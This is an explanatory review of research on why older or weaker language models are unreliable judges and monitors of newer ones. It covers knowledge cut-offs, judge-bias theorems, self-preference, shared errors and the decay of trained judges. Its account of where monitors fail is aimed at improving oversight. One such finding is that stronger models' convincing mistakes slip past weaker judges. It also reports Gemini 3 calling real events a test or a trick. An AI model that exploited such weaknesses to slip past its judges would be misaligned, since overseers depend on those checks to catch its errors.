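# Why older AI models struggle to assess newer ones, and what that means for testing and governing new systems

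## Why an older AI model can fail to recognise what a newer one can do

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers increasingly use other LLMs to assess them. A *judge* scores or compares another model's answers. A *monitor* reads another model's actions or reasoning during use and flags anything suspicious. Researchers test a judge or monitor by comparing its verdicts with *ground truth*, the correct score or answer established by a more reliable source.

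*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studies a typical case. One model answers a question by citing a technical standard, and a judge checks whether that standard is still in force before the answer reaches a user. The ground truth is the publisher's index of which standard replaced which.

The judge or monitor is often older and weaker than the model it assesses. This is partly unavoidable, because when a new frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) appears, there may be no stronger model to check it. The developer can use the new model itself, a rival model of about the same strength, or a predecessor.

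### Why developers use older models as assessors

Cost and speed are the obvious reasons. Even the small study by Shah and colleagues required more than a thousand verdicts from each judge, covering 192 answers under six conditions. A monitor may have to read everything a busy model does in real time. The time per verdict also varies a lot. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on spotting fabricated academic references. A model that reasons at length before answering took about 19 seconds per reference, while models that answer directly took 1 to 10 seconds.

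A checker that is cheap to run can still leave people with most of the work. The smaller downloadable models in the same study flagged more than 95% of references as fabricated, so a person would have had to recheck nearly all of them.

Then there is familiarity. A team that has used one judge for a year has prompts that suit it and old scores to compare with new ones. If the team changes the judge, it can no longer tell whether a new score reflects the model or the marker. (Keeping the same judge is no guarantee either. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine papers in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same name.)

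Developers also have more reason to trust a model that people have already studied. Outside researchers have had months to find out how an older model errs and whether it misleads its users. A new model has no such record, and letting it grade itself is circular. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges favour their own answers and those of closely related models. This bias is a reason against using either the new model or a predecessor from the same developer as the judge.

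### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Older models cannot assess newer ones" could mean that the older model cannot do the task, that it cannot check the result, that it has no information about systems this capable, or that tests designed around the older model do not measure the new ability. Any one of these can be true without the others.

**The older model cannot do the task.** *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) reports that in June 2023 the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, and that by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had overtaken human experts on them. The 2023 model could not have produced o1's answers. With an answer key, it could still have marked many of them, because it would only have had to compare two short answers.

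**It cannot check the result.** Without the key, the 2023 model would have had to follow a chain of scientific reasoning that it could not have constructed, and a fluent wrong step looks much like a right one. Checks can also fail on simpler material. Kim and colleagues changed a word or two in a real paper's title, or replaced its authors with those from another paper, and these were the hardest fabrications for almost every model to catch. Catching them requires exact bibliographic details that are in a database but often missing from a model's memory.

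**An older model has no information that newer systems exist.** Its training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cut-off. When it judges a newer system's work, it might understand the work and still reject it, because everything in its training data suggests that no AI system could have produced it.

**Tests designed around the older model do not measure the new ability.** This can happen even when the judge makes no mistake, because people who write tests choose questions based on what current models get right and wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind put together 544 easy prompts, looking for ones where a frontier model's failure would be surprising. One task was to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

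The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the scoring required a model to succeed every time, across repeats and close variants of a prompt, their average fell to 85.8%. These scores help measure reliability, but they don't show the most difficult work the same generation of models can do. The paper's introduction mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

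A test can be too easy to tell strong models apart (a ceiling effect) or so hard that weak models all score near zero (a floor effect). Either way, the scores don't reflect real differences between the models. Lovely described a similar problem with human users, most of whom never do graduate-level science and so had no chance to notice that models had become good at it.

### What a knowledge cut-off does

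Developers stop collecting training data some time before they release a model, so every model is already somewhat out of date at release, and it can stay in use for a long time afterwards. *Re-Search* (November 2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, used six models with stated or estimated training cut-offs between June 2024 and August 2025. Even the most recent was about fifteen months behind. None of the six has any record of the frontier models of 2026 unless someone supplies that information through the prompt or a search tool.

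Training cut-off dates are imprecise. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating cut-offs, found several models with more than one partial cut-off, possibly from different stages of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cut-off. Developers also add later facts through the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. A model's release date is a safer outer limit for what it learned in training.

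The best-documented case of a model rejecting true recent facts is Google's Gemini 3. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it in November 2025, a day before its release. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. It denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of tricking it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date once it had web access.

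Web access did not fully solve the problem. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reproduces parts of Gemini 3.0 Pro's visible reasoning from February 2026. When asked which LLMs were at the frontier, the model ran a search, found GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, and described these real models as "fictional projections". It also mistook real news from 2026 for satire or a test of its behaviour. However, the post reports that the model's final answers were nearly always reasonable.

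Whether a cut-off leads to disbelief seems to depend a good deal on how developers train the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced Gemini's "date confusion" mostly to fine-tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from example responses. The team took an early version of Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from the training set of a different model, Olmo 3. The confusion persisted when the example responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's own training set. Deleting the examples that mentioned dates had almost no effect.

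These are anecdotes about one family of models. A study by Kim and colleagues gives better evidence that cut-offs distort actual verdicts. They gave twelve models references to papers from 2021 to 2023, some genuine and some fabricated, and then a second set in which the genuine papers dated from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine older papers and 75.9% of the genuine recent ones. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, largely treated unfamiliar papers as fakes, wrongly flagging between 59.5% and 88.7% of the recent ones. Another of the eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had wrongly flagged only 10% of the older papers.

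The two Claude models, which had the latest cut-offs of the twelve, held steady at 7.3% and 12.0%. Kim and colleagues caution that this doesn't show a later cut-off solves the problem, because the two models may have seen those papers in training and both come from one developer. The exact percentages also vary a lot with the wording of the prompt, though the ranking of the models barely changes.

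Reminding a model of its cut-off reduced the false alarms, mostly because the model then gave no verdict. Giving it a simple form of search worked badly, even on the older papers. GPT-5.1 with database access caught 96.7% of the fabrications but wrongly flagged 47.8% of the genuine papers, because it tended to flag a paper as soon as any one database lacked the entry.

An out-of-date model can also make the opposite mistake and accept an outdated answer. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a hypothetical judge that prefers an answer based on the World Health Organization's 2020 guidelines to one based on the current version. Tests of models answering questions suggest that this worry is sound. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on laws that had changed after their cut-offs. Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, which is worse than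 guessing on a question with two possible answers, and its legal reasoning was never correct. The models mostly applied the old law with confidence and rarely declined to answer. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from after its cut-off.

A model is always released after its training cut-off, so new models are poorly informed about themselves as well. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which the latest Claude and OpenAI models were asked which model they were, without the system prompt that normally includes this information. They named the right family but not the version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They barely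 revised their estimates after getting web access and the means to test themselves. Variengien suspects that training text about earlier models shapes these estimates more than anything the models have done themselves. If that is right, replacing an old judge with a new one will not by itself ensure that the judge has an accurate idea of what new models can do.

### Checking can be easier than doing

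The main reason for hope is that an assessor often doesn't need to match the model it assesses. Someone looking for the prime factors of 1,022,117 by dividing it by each prime in turn would succeed on the 169th attempt. If a stronger calculator proposes 1,009 × 1,013, they can check the answer with one multiplication. The gap between finding the factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. When the two primes have hundreds of digits each, an ordinary computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no published method lets it find them from their product in a practical amount of time.

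The example is an easy case because the question is exact and the check is mechanical. Some tasks allow such a check for only one of the possible answers. If a model reports a security flaw in a program, a tester can try the attack, but no comparable test can confirm a report that the program has no flaws. A business plan or a policy memo may have no decisive check at all, at least until someone has acted on it.

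AI models used as judges also fail at checks that should be simple. Lee and colleagues replaced the correct entries in an answer key with wrong ones, then asked thirteen judges to grade answers using only the key. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it kept relying on what it had learned in training instead of the key. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any set. The result probably overstates the trouble judges would have with real new information, because the wrong entries were made up and judges followed the key more readily on fast-changing facts.

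Shah and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that their judges trusted the supplied record too much. They deleted half the entries from the index of replaced standards and looked at 24 citations of outdated standards that the index no longer listed as replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 when it saw only the text of the old and new standards, but just one when it also saw a line from the damaged index listing the old standard as in force. The other three judges also got worse, two of them less steeply. This is a small test on one collection of documents, but it shows that giving a judge outside information can hurt as well as help.

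How well an older model can assess a newer one therefore depends on the task and on what the older model has to work with. Kim and colleagues got their best results when a rule-based program looked up each reference first and a language model checked only the entries that the program could not settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, this method caught 99% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine papers. Kim and colleagues treat those figures as an upper limit on performance because they developed the program alongside the test.

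## A weaker judge scoring a stronger model

A newly released model may be better than any model available to judge it. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much an older judge's verdicts can be worth in that situation, measured in *true labels*. These are ground-truth marks, such as those from experts, and they cost far more than a model's verdicts. The main theorem shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, its verdicts can at best double the value of the true labels, no matter how many verdicts it gives.

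### How a better model can get a lower score

In this set-up, every answer gets a mark of 1 or 0. The mark can stand for right or wrong in an exam, better or worse than a rival's answer, or safe or unsafe. A model's *true score* is the share of its answers that deserve a 1, and its *judge score* is the share that the judge marks 1. *Judge bias* is the judge score minus the true score. *Agreement* is the share of answers that the judge marks correctly.

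In the simplest case, the judge takes the test and the evaluator uses the judge's answers as the key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, plus 5 more for A and 15 more for B.

| Questions | Judge | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | right | right | right |
| 81–85 | wrong | right | right |
| 86–95 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 96–100 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
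| True score | 80 | 85 | 95 |
| Score using the judge's answers as the key | 100 | 95 | 85 |

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so all 15 of A's mistakes match the judge's. The judge gives A credit for 80 right answers and 15 wrong ones, for a score of 95. B shares only 5 mistakes with the judge, so it scores 85. The judge bias is +10 for A and −10 for B, which reverses their ranking. A model loses a point for each of the judge's mistakes it avoids, so a perfect model would score 80.

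Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens on yes/no questions whenever the models get right everything that the judge gets right. Real classifiers often come close to meeting this condition. In earlier work that they cite, the more accurate of two classifiers usually got right most of what the other did.

The effect is weaker with more than two options, because two models can then be wrong in different ways. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, to rank the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting order was badly scrambled, but not reversed.

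### Why high agreement is no protection

Developers often defend a judge by citing its agreement with experts. In the example above, agreement is 80% for both models because it counts the judge's errors regardless of direction. Of the judge's 20 errors on each model, 15 are undeserved credit for A and 15 are undeserved penalties for B.

If agreement is r, the judge bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Two models' true scores must therefore differ by more than 2(1 − r) to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. At 90% agreement, that is more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by only a point or two, and guaranteeing the right order for a two-point gap requires agreement above 99%.

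Agreement can also be high when the judge's verdicts contain no information. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge approves 95% of answers at random, agreement is 90.5% and the judge bias is zero, but the answers it approves are no more likely to be right than the ones it rejects. Dorner and colleagues suggest a better measure, *balanced agreement*, which averages the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The random judge scores 50%, the same as a coin flip.

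A poor judge can still rank models well. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, and it preserved the MMLU ranking almost perfectly. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that a judge marking answers right or wrong will rank models correctly, given enough data, if its error rates are the same for every model and it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. With three or more possible marks, such as a scale from 1 to 5, even unlimited data does not guarantee the correct ranking without further assumptions about the judge.

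A judge does the most damage when its errors depend on which model's answer it is scoring. This is a particular concern with a new model, because an older judge is most likely to misjudge the correct answers that older models don't give.

### Correcting the judge with a few true labels

Statisticians have a remedy for judge bias called *prediction-powered inference*. The evaluator has the judge mark a large number of answers, and has both the judge and experts mark a small random sample. The sample shows how far off the judge is on average, and the evaluator adds the difference:

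corrected score = average judge mark on the large set + average of (true mark − judge mark) on the small set

Suppose the judge gives model B an average score of 85% on 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, experts give an average of 95% and the judge gives 85%. Adding this 10-point difference to the judge's original score gives a corrected score of 95%.

The result is correct on average, however biased the judge is. It still contains chance error, most of which comes from the small sample. If the judge's marks follow the experts' closely, the differences between them vary little and a small sample is enough. If they don't, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A refined version gives the judge less weight in that case, so the result is never less precise than one based on the experts' marks alone.

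The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true labels on the tested model's answers. With unlimited judge marks, each true label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) true labels without the judge, which is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method (one that is correct on average) can do better, provided the evaluator samples answers at random and knows nothing about the judge except its marks.

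Why does a judge no better than the model do so badly by this measure? For marks of 1 and 0, ρ² is the product of two differences:

- the share of right answers among those the judge accepts, minus the share among those it rejects
- the share of right answers that the judge accepts, minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts

Now suppose that the judge's agreement is no higher than the model's true score. Agreement counts the right answers that the judge accepts plus the wrong answers that it rejects. The true score counts the right answers that it accepts plus the right answers that it rejects. The judge must therefore reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones, and at least half of what it rejects is right. That limits the first difference to one half. The second cannot exceed 1, so ρ² is at most one half and each true label is worth at most two. (This short argument assumes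 a positive correlation. Dorner and colleagues' proof covers every judge with agreement of at least 50%.)

The ceiling can be reached, or nearly reached. If a model gets 98 of 100 answers right, and the judge rejects both wrong answers along with two right ones, then ρ² is about 0.49 and 100 true labels are worth 196. The yes/no example is close to the opposite extreme, with ρ² below 0.01, so 100 true labels are worth about 101. If a model correctly answers every yes/no question that its judge does, and the judge is right more than half the time, Dorner and colleagues put the maximum gain at 12.5%.

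### What real judges achieved

Dorner and colleagues then calculated the best possible multiplier for real judges, using models from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU it was below two, often far below, except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, which is weaker than GPT-4.

They also used MT-Bench, a test of chatbots in which experts pick the better of two answers. GPT-4's verdicts on six models sometimes came close to doubling the value of the experts' labels but never did. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering test, the strongest model they tried also fell short of doubling the labels' value, even when judging the weakest model.

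Results improved somewhat when the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave a probability for each answer instead of a plain yes or no. The multiplier rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was 5% lower than the judge's, but remained below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4.

The theorem doesn't depend on any particular model, so it applies to the judges of 2026 wherever its conditions hold. The measurements are more dated and don't show how close current judges come to the ceiling. An evaluator who needs 1,000 expert labels to measure a new model precisely enough would still need at least 500 with help from a judge no better than that model.

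### Where the limit does not apply

The main exception is tasks where judging is easier than answering, such as checking a pair of prime factors. Dorner and colleagues extended their result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the ceiling rises to 2/ε. For a model that gets 10% of its answers wrong, a judge that gets 5% of its verdicts wrong could make each true label worth up to four, and one that gets 1% wrong could make it worth up to twenty.

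Whether judging is easier depends on the subject. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong, so a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit for a pair if it chose a different answer the second time.

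GPT-4o picked the right answer in 56.6% of pairs as a judge. It solved 54.6% of the same questions when asked directly, so judging was hardly easier overall. But the gap between judging and solving varied widely by subject. In mathematics GPT-4o scored 75.0% as a judge and 58.9% as a solver, while in coding it scored 59.5% as a judge and 73.8% as a solver. The three other models that Tan and colleagues compared in this way also scored higher as judges than as solvers in mathematics, and lower in coding.

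Later models scored much higher, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% in early 2025. But o3-mini was marking answers that the older GPT-4o had written, so its score shows that a strong model can check a weaker one. It doesn't show how well a judge can assess a model at its own level.

Dorner and colleagues also make an exception for specialised judges when there is plenty of data to train them. JudgeBench offers some support for this. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that the company Skywork trained to score answers got 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary model, and a larger Skywork model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.3%. But specialised training doesn't always produce a good judge. Most judges fine-tuned on human preferences or GPT-4's verdicts scored about 40% or less, and a judge that had several models debate each pair scored 34%.

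Judges that read a model's reasoning can also err in the opposite direction from the yes/no example. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had eight models mark each other's mathematics. The judges reliably identified which of two models was better on average. But when only the weaker model had the right answer, their accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models write more convincingly even when they are wrong. A judge like this may rank models correctly and still accept a strong model's mistakes, which is a serious flaw if the purpose is to find them.

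Finally, the theorem covers only unbiased methods, and an evaluator who tolerates a small bias can sometimes get a more precise estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and use the human labels to rule out implausible error rates. Their method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Even a 30% cut is only about what 40% more labels would achieve, so the evaluator still needs experts.

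### Using the newest model as the judge

A developer could replace an old judge with the newest model, but if that is also the model under test, it has to recognise mistakes it has just made. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. A rival of equal strength avoids this problem, but the factor-two ceiling still applies on yes/no questions, because the theorem only requires that the judge be no more accurate than the model it judges.

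Judges also tend to favour their own answers, a bias known as self-preference. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises research in which leading models could recognise their own writing, and the better they recognised it, the more they favoured it. Some of this may be poor judging, because a model that gets a question wrong is likely to approve the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared earlier findings with a baseline that allows for this, only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant, but those examples accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

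Hiding the name of the model being judged helps with part of the problem. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate selections of story constraints, which reveal nothing about the style of the model that chose them. The models did not favour their own selections when these were unlabelled, but once labels were added, they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false.

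Hiding a model's identity from the judge can't remove mistakes that the two share. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models give the same answer, including the same wrong answer, than would be expected by chance given their accuracies. They then had nine judge models mark free-text answers to exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After adjustment for the models' accuracy, the correlation was weaker but still significant for every judge.

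One of the paper's examples resembles models A and B. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

A judge from another developer should help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more when models share a developer or base architecture. It also finds more overlap between more accurate models. Goel and colleagues saw the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. If the trend continues, a newer, more accurate judge will make fewer mistakes, but the new model will share a larger proportion of them. The evidence so far is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, mostly with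 open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, and Goel and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

More recent work suggests that the problem isn't confined to that generation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and the errors still overlapped when the researchers used each vendor's more advanced tier. One possible explanation is shared training. Another is that the human raters were following unwritten conventions, in which case some of the "errors" are disagreements about the rules.

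New judges are also inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges pairs of answers in both orders. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, in which one model had written all the answers. Asking a judge to write its own marking criteria first reduced the inconsistency by 16%, and panels of several models improved results by up to 15%. Human judges were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, so their labels aren't fully reliable either.

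*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often disagree about correctness and factual accuracy. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which was more harmful. They agreed only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

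An answer key can make up for much of what a judge lacks. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a key helps, using 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is. They computed every correct answer from a database of 45,441 device records. A small model, Qwen3-14B, answered each question under six setups, five with different ways of looking up information and one with no lookup. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were right.

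The main judge was Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than the one it was marking. With the key, its verdicts matched the true marks 99.4% of the time. Without the key, they matched 84.9% of the time, compared with 79.6% for a judge that rejected every answer, and it rejected 30.7% of the right answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Those error rates imply a ρ² of about 0.31, so adding its unaided verdicts to 100 true labels would be as useful as having about 145 true labels at most.

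Opus's greater strength was therefore not enough, because it lacked the information needed to check the answers. Providing up to eight passages from the research literature barely helped, since a few passages cannot confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. With the passages, Opus estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, but only because the right answers it rejected and the wrong ones it accepted almost cancelled out. These errors may not cancel out for an individual system. Without any supporting material, Opus put the accuracy of the best of the six systems at 66.4%, when it was actually 52.6%.

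Two small judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, did much worse without the answer key. Both gave the top rank to the system that had no lookup, although only 4.2% of its answers were right, the lowest share of the six systems. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers. Qwen3-14B had also written those answers, from memory, so it probably accepted some of them because it made the same errors as a judge.

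An answer key may omit correct answers, and a judge may not follow it, as Lee and colleagues found with GPT-4o. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but the reference answers did not cover. Judges with only the references gave them average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. In a set of 624 answers, reference-based marking wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Such gaps could be a particular problem when scoring a new model, which may give correct answers that the key's writers had not thought of.

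For the many tasks that have no single correct answer, an evaluator can give the judge a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in professional finance, a rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge's scores and those of human experts from 0.204 to 0.627. Human graders using the rubric reached a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert.

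## Training with older models' answers and labels

A developer can also train a model specifically to judge, as Skywork did. The training examples have to come from existing models, so the judge soon has to grade answers from newer models that were not in its training data. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer ones. An earlier OpenAI experiment seems to conflict with this finding, because strong models trained on a weak model's labels outperformed the weak model.

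### How long a trained judge lasts

Singh and colleagues had nine models, released between June 2024 and March 2025, attempt olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers, 20 times each. Four older or smaller models (the "weak generators") got 17% to 26% of their attempts right, and five newer or larger ones (the "strong generators") got 42% to 50%.

The researchers then tested judges as JudgeBench does, on pairs of answers from a single generator, one right and one wrong. A judge had to pick the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

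They trained three models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Each learned from about 70,000 pairs, either all weak answers or all strong ones, and never from its own answers. There were three training recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the judge correct verdicts with explanations, in this case written by GPT-4o.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it a correct and an incorrect verdict on the same pair, and trains it to prefer the correct one.
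- The third recipe combines the two.

Two differences measure how well a judge ages:

FutureProof = weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers − its accuracy on weak answers

RefreshAdvantage = strong-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers − weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers

These are the accuracies, in per cent, on problems that the judges had not seen in training:

| Judge and recipe | Weak-trained, weak answers | Weak-trained, strong answers | Strong-trained, strong answers | Strong-trained, weak answers |
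|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 57.2 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
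| Mistral Small 24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

For Mistral Small with both recipes, FutureProof is 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 points and RefreshAdvantage is 71.1 − 65.2 = 5.9 points. Across all nine cases, FutureProof was negative, from −0.9 to −6.2 points, and RefreshAdvantage was positive, from 0.3 points to 7.6 for Ministral with both recipes.

The FutureProof result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the drop it measures may occur because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Before any training, the same three models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the weak-trained judges.

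RefreshAdvantage doesn't have this problem, because it compares two judges on the same answers. The average gain from newer training data was about 4 points. Judges trained on strong answers also did better on strong answers than on weak ones in eight of the nine cases, even though strong answers are harder for an untrained judge.

Still, the old training data were far from useless. Untrained, Mistral Small got 38.0% on strong answers. Training on weak answers with both recipes took it to 65.2%, and training on strong answers to 71.1%, so the old data delivered about 82% of the improvement that the new data did. In eight of the nine cases the share was above three-quarters. (The exception was Llama with DPO, at 47%.)

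Retraining a judge on newer models' answers did little harm to its marking of older models. On weaker models' answers, judges trained on stronger models' answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weaker models' answers. A team that retrains its judge on current models' answers can therefore usually keep using it for older models, although the scores will not be exactly comparable.

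### Updating the judge, and asking it new questions

Singh and colleagues also tried a cheaper update, in which they took the weak-trained DPO judges and trained them a little further on strong answers. They report that the benefit of retraining from scratch then "largely disappears" for two of the three judges. Their raw accuracies don't support this:

| Judge (DPO), accuracy on strong answers | Weak-trained | Updated | Retrained from scratch |
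|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The near-zero differences behind their conclusion match the gap between the updated judge and the old one, not the retrained one, so the update barely helped those two judges. They did perform more evenly across weak and strong answers, but mainly because they got worse on the weak ones. The update used only about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for full retraining, so a longer update might have done better.

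New questions lowered the judges' accuracy more than new models did. Judges were less accurate on problems they had never seen than on training problems with fresh answers in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for the strong-trained Mistral Small with both recipes. A new model often arrives with a new test, so a judge faces both changes at once. The weak-trained Mistral Small scored 76.9% on weak answers to familiar problems and 65.2% on strong answers to unfamiliar ones.

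On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics, the effects were smaller. FutureProof was between −0.1 and −1.8 points, and RefreshAdvantage was between 1.3 and 4.4. Singh and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the subject. The judges for this test also trained on 10,000 pairs instead of 70,000, which might partly explain the smaller effects.

A more important limit on applying the experiment to frontier models is that it leaves out every problem that only the newer models could solve. The weak and strong sets contain the same problems, which makes the comparison fair, but a problem entered the weak set only if some weak generator had solved it at least once in 20 attempts. The gap between the generations is also modest, at roughly 25 percentage points and less than a year. The experiment therefore measures how well a judge assesses new answers to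 problems the older models could solve, and a judge could well do worse on problems they could not solve.

### How a student can surpass a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a future in which people have to supervise models much more capable than themselves. Such a model might write a million lines of complicated code, and nobody could reliably tell whether it was safe to run. To study this problem with models that already existed, the OpenAI team replaced the human supervisor with a small model.

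Researchers first trained a small model on a task using correct labels, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure how well it could do with good supervision. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared a general design and training data, but the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The teacher was therefore weaker than the student, but not from an older generation.

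The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60%, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, then PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

Training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, so it isn't obvious why PGR should ever be above 0. Burns and colleagues argue that the student does not need to learn the task from the teacher. A large model trained on a great deal of text already has some internal representation of whether a sentence is positive or a claim is true, and the labels only have to indicate which one to use. If most of the labels fit "this claim is true", the student can easily learn that rule. The teacher's mistakes come from the limits of a small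 model and may be harder to fit than the rule.

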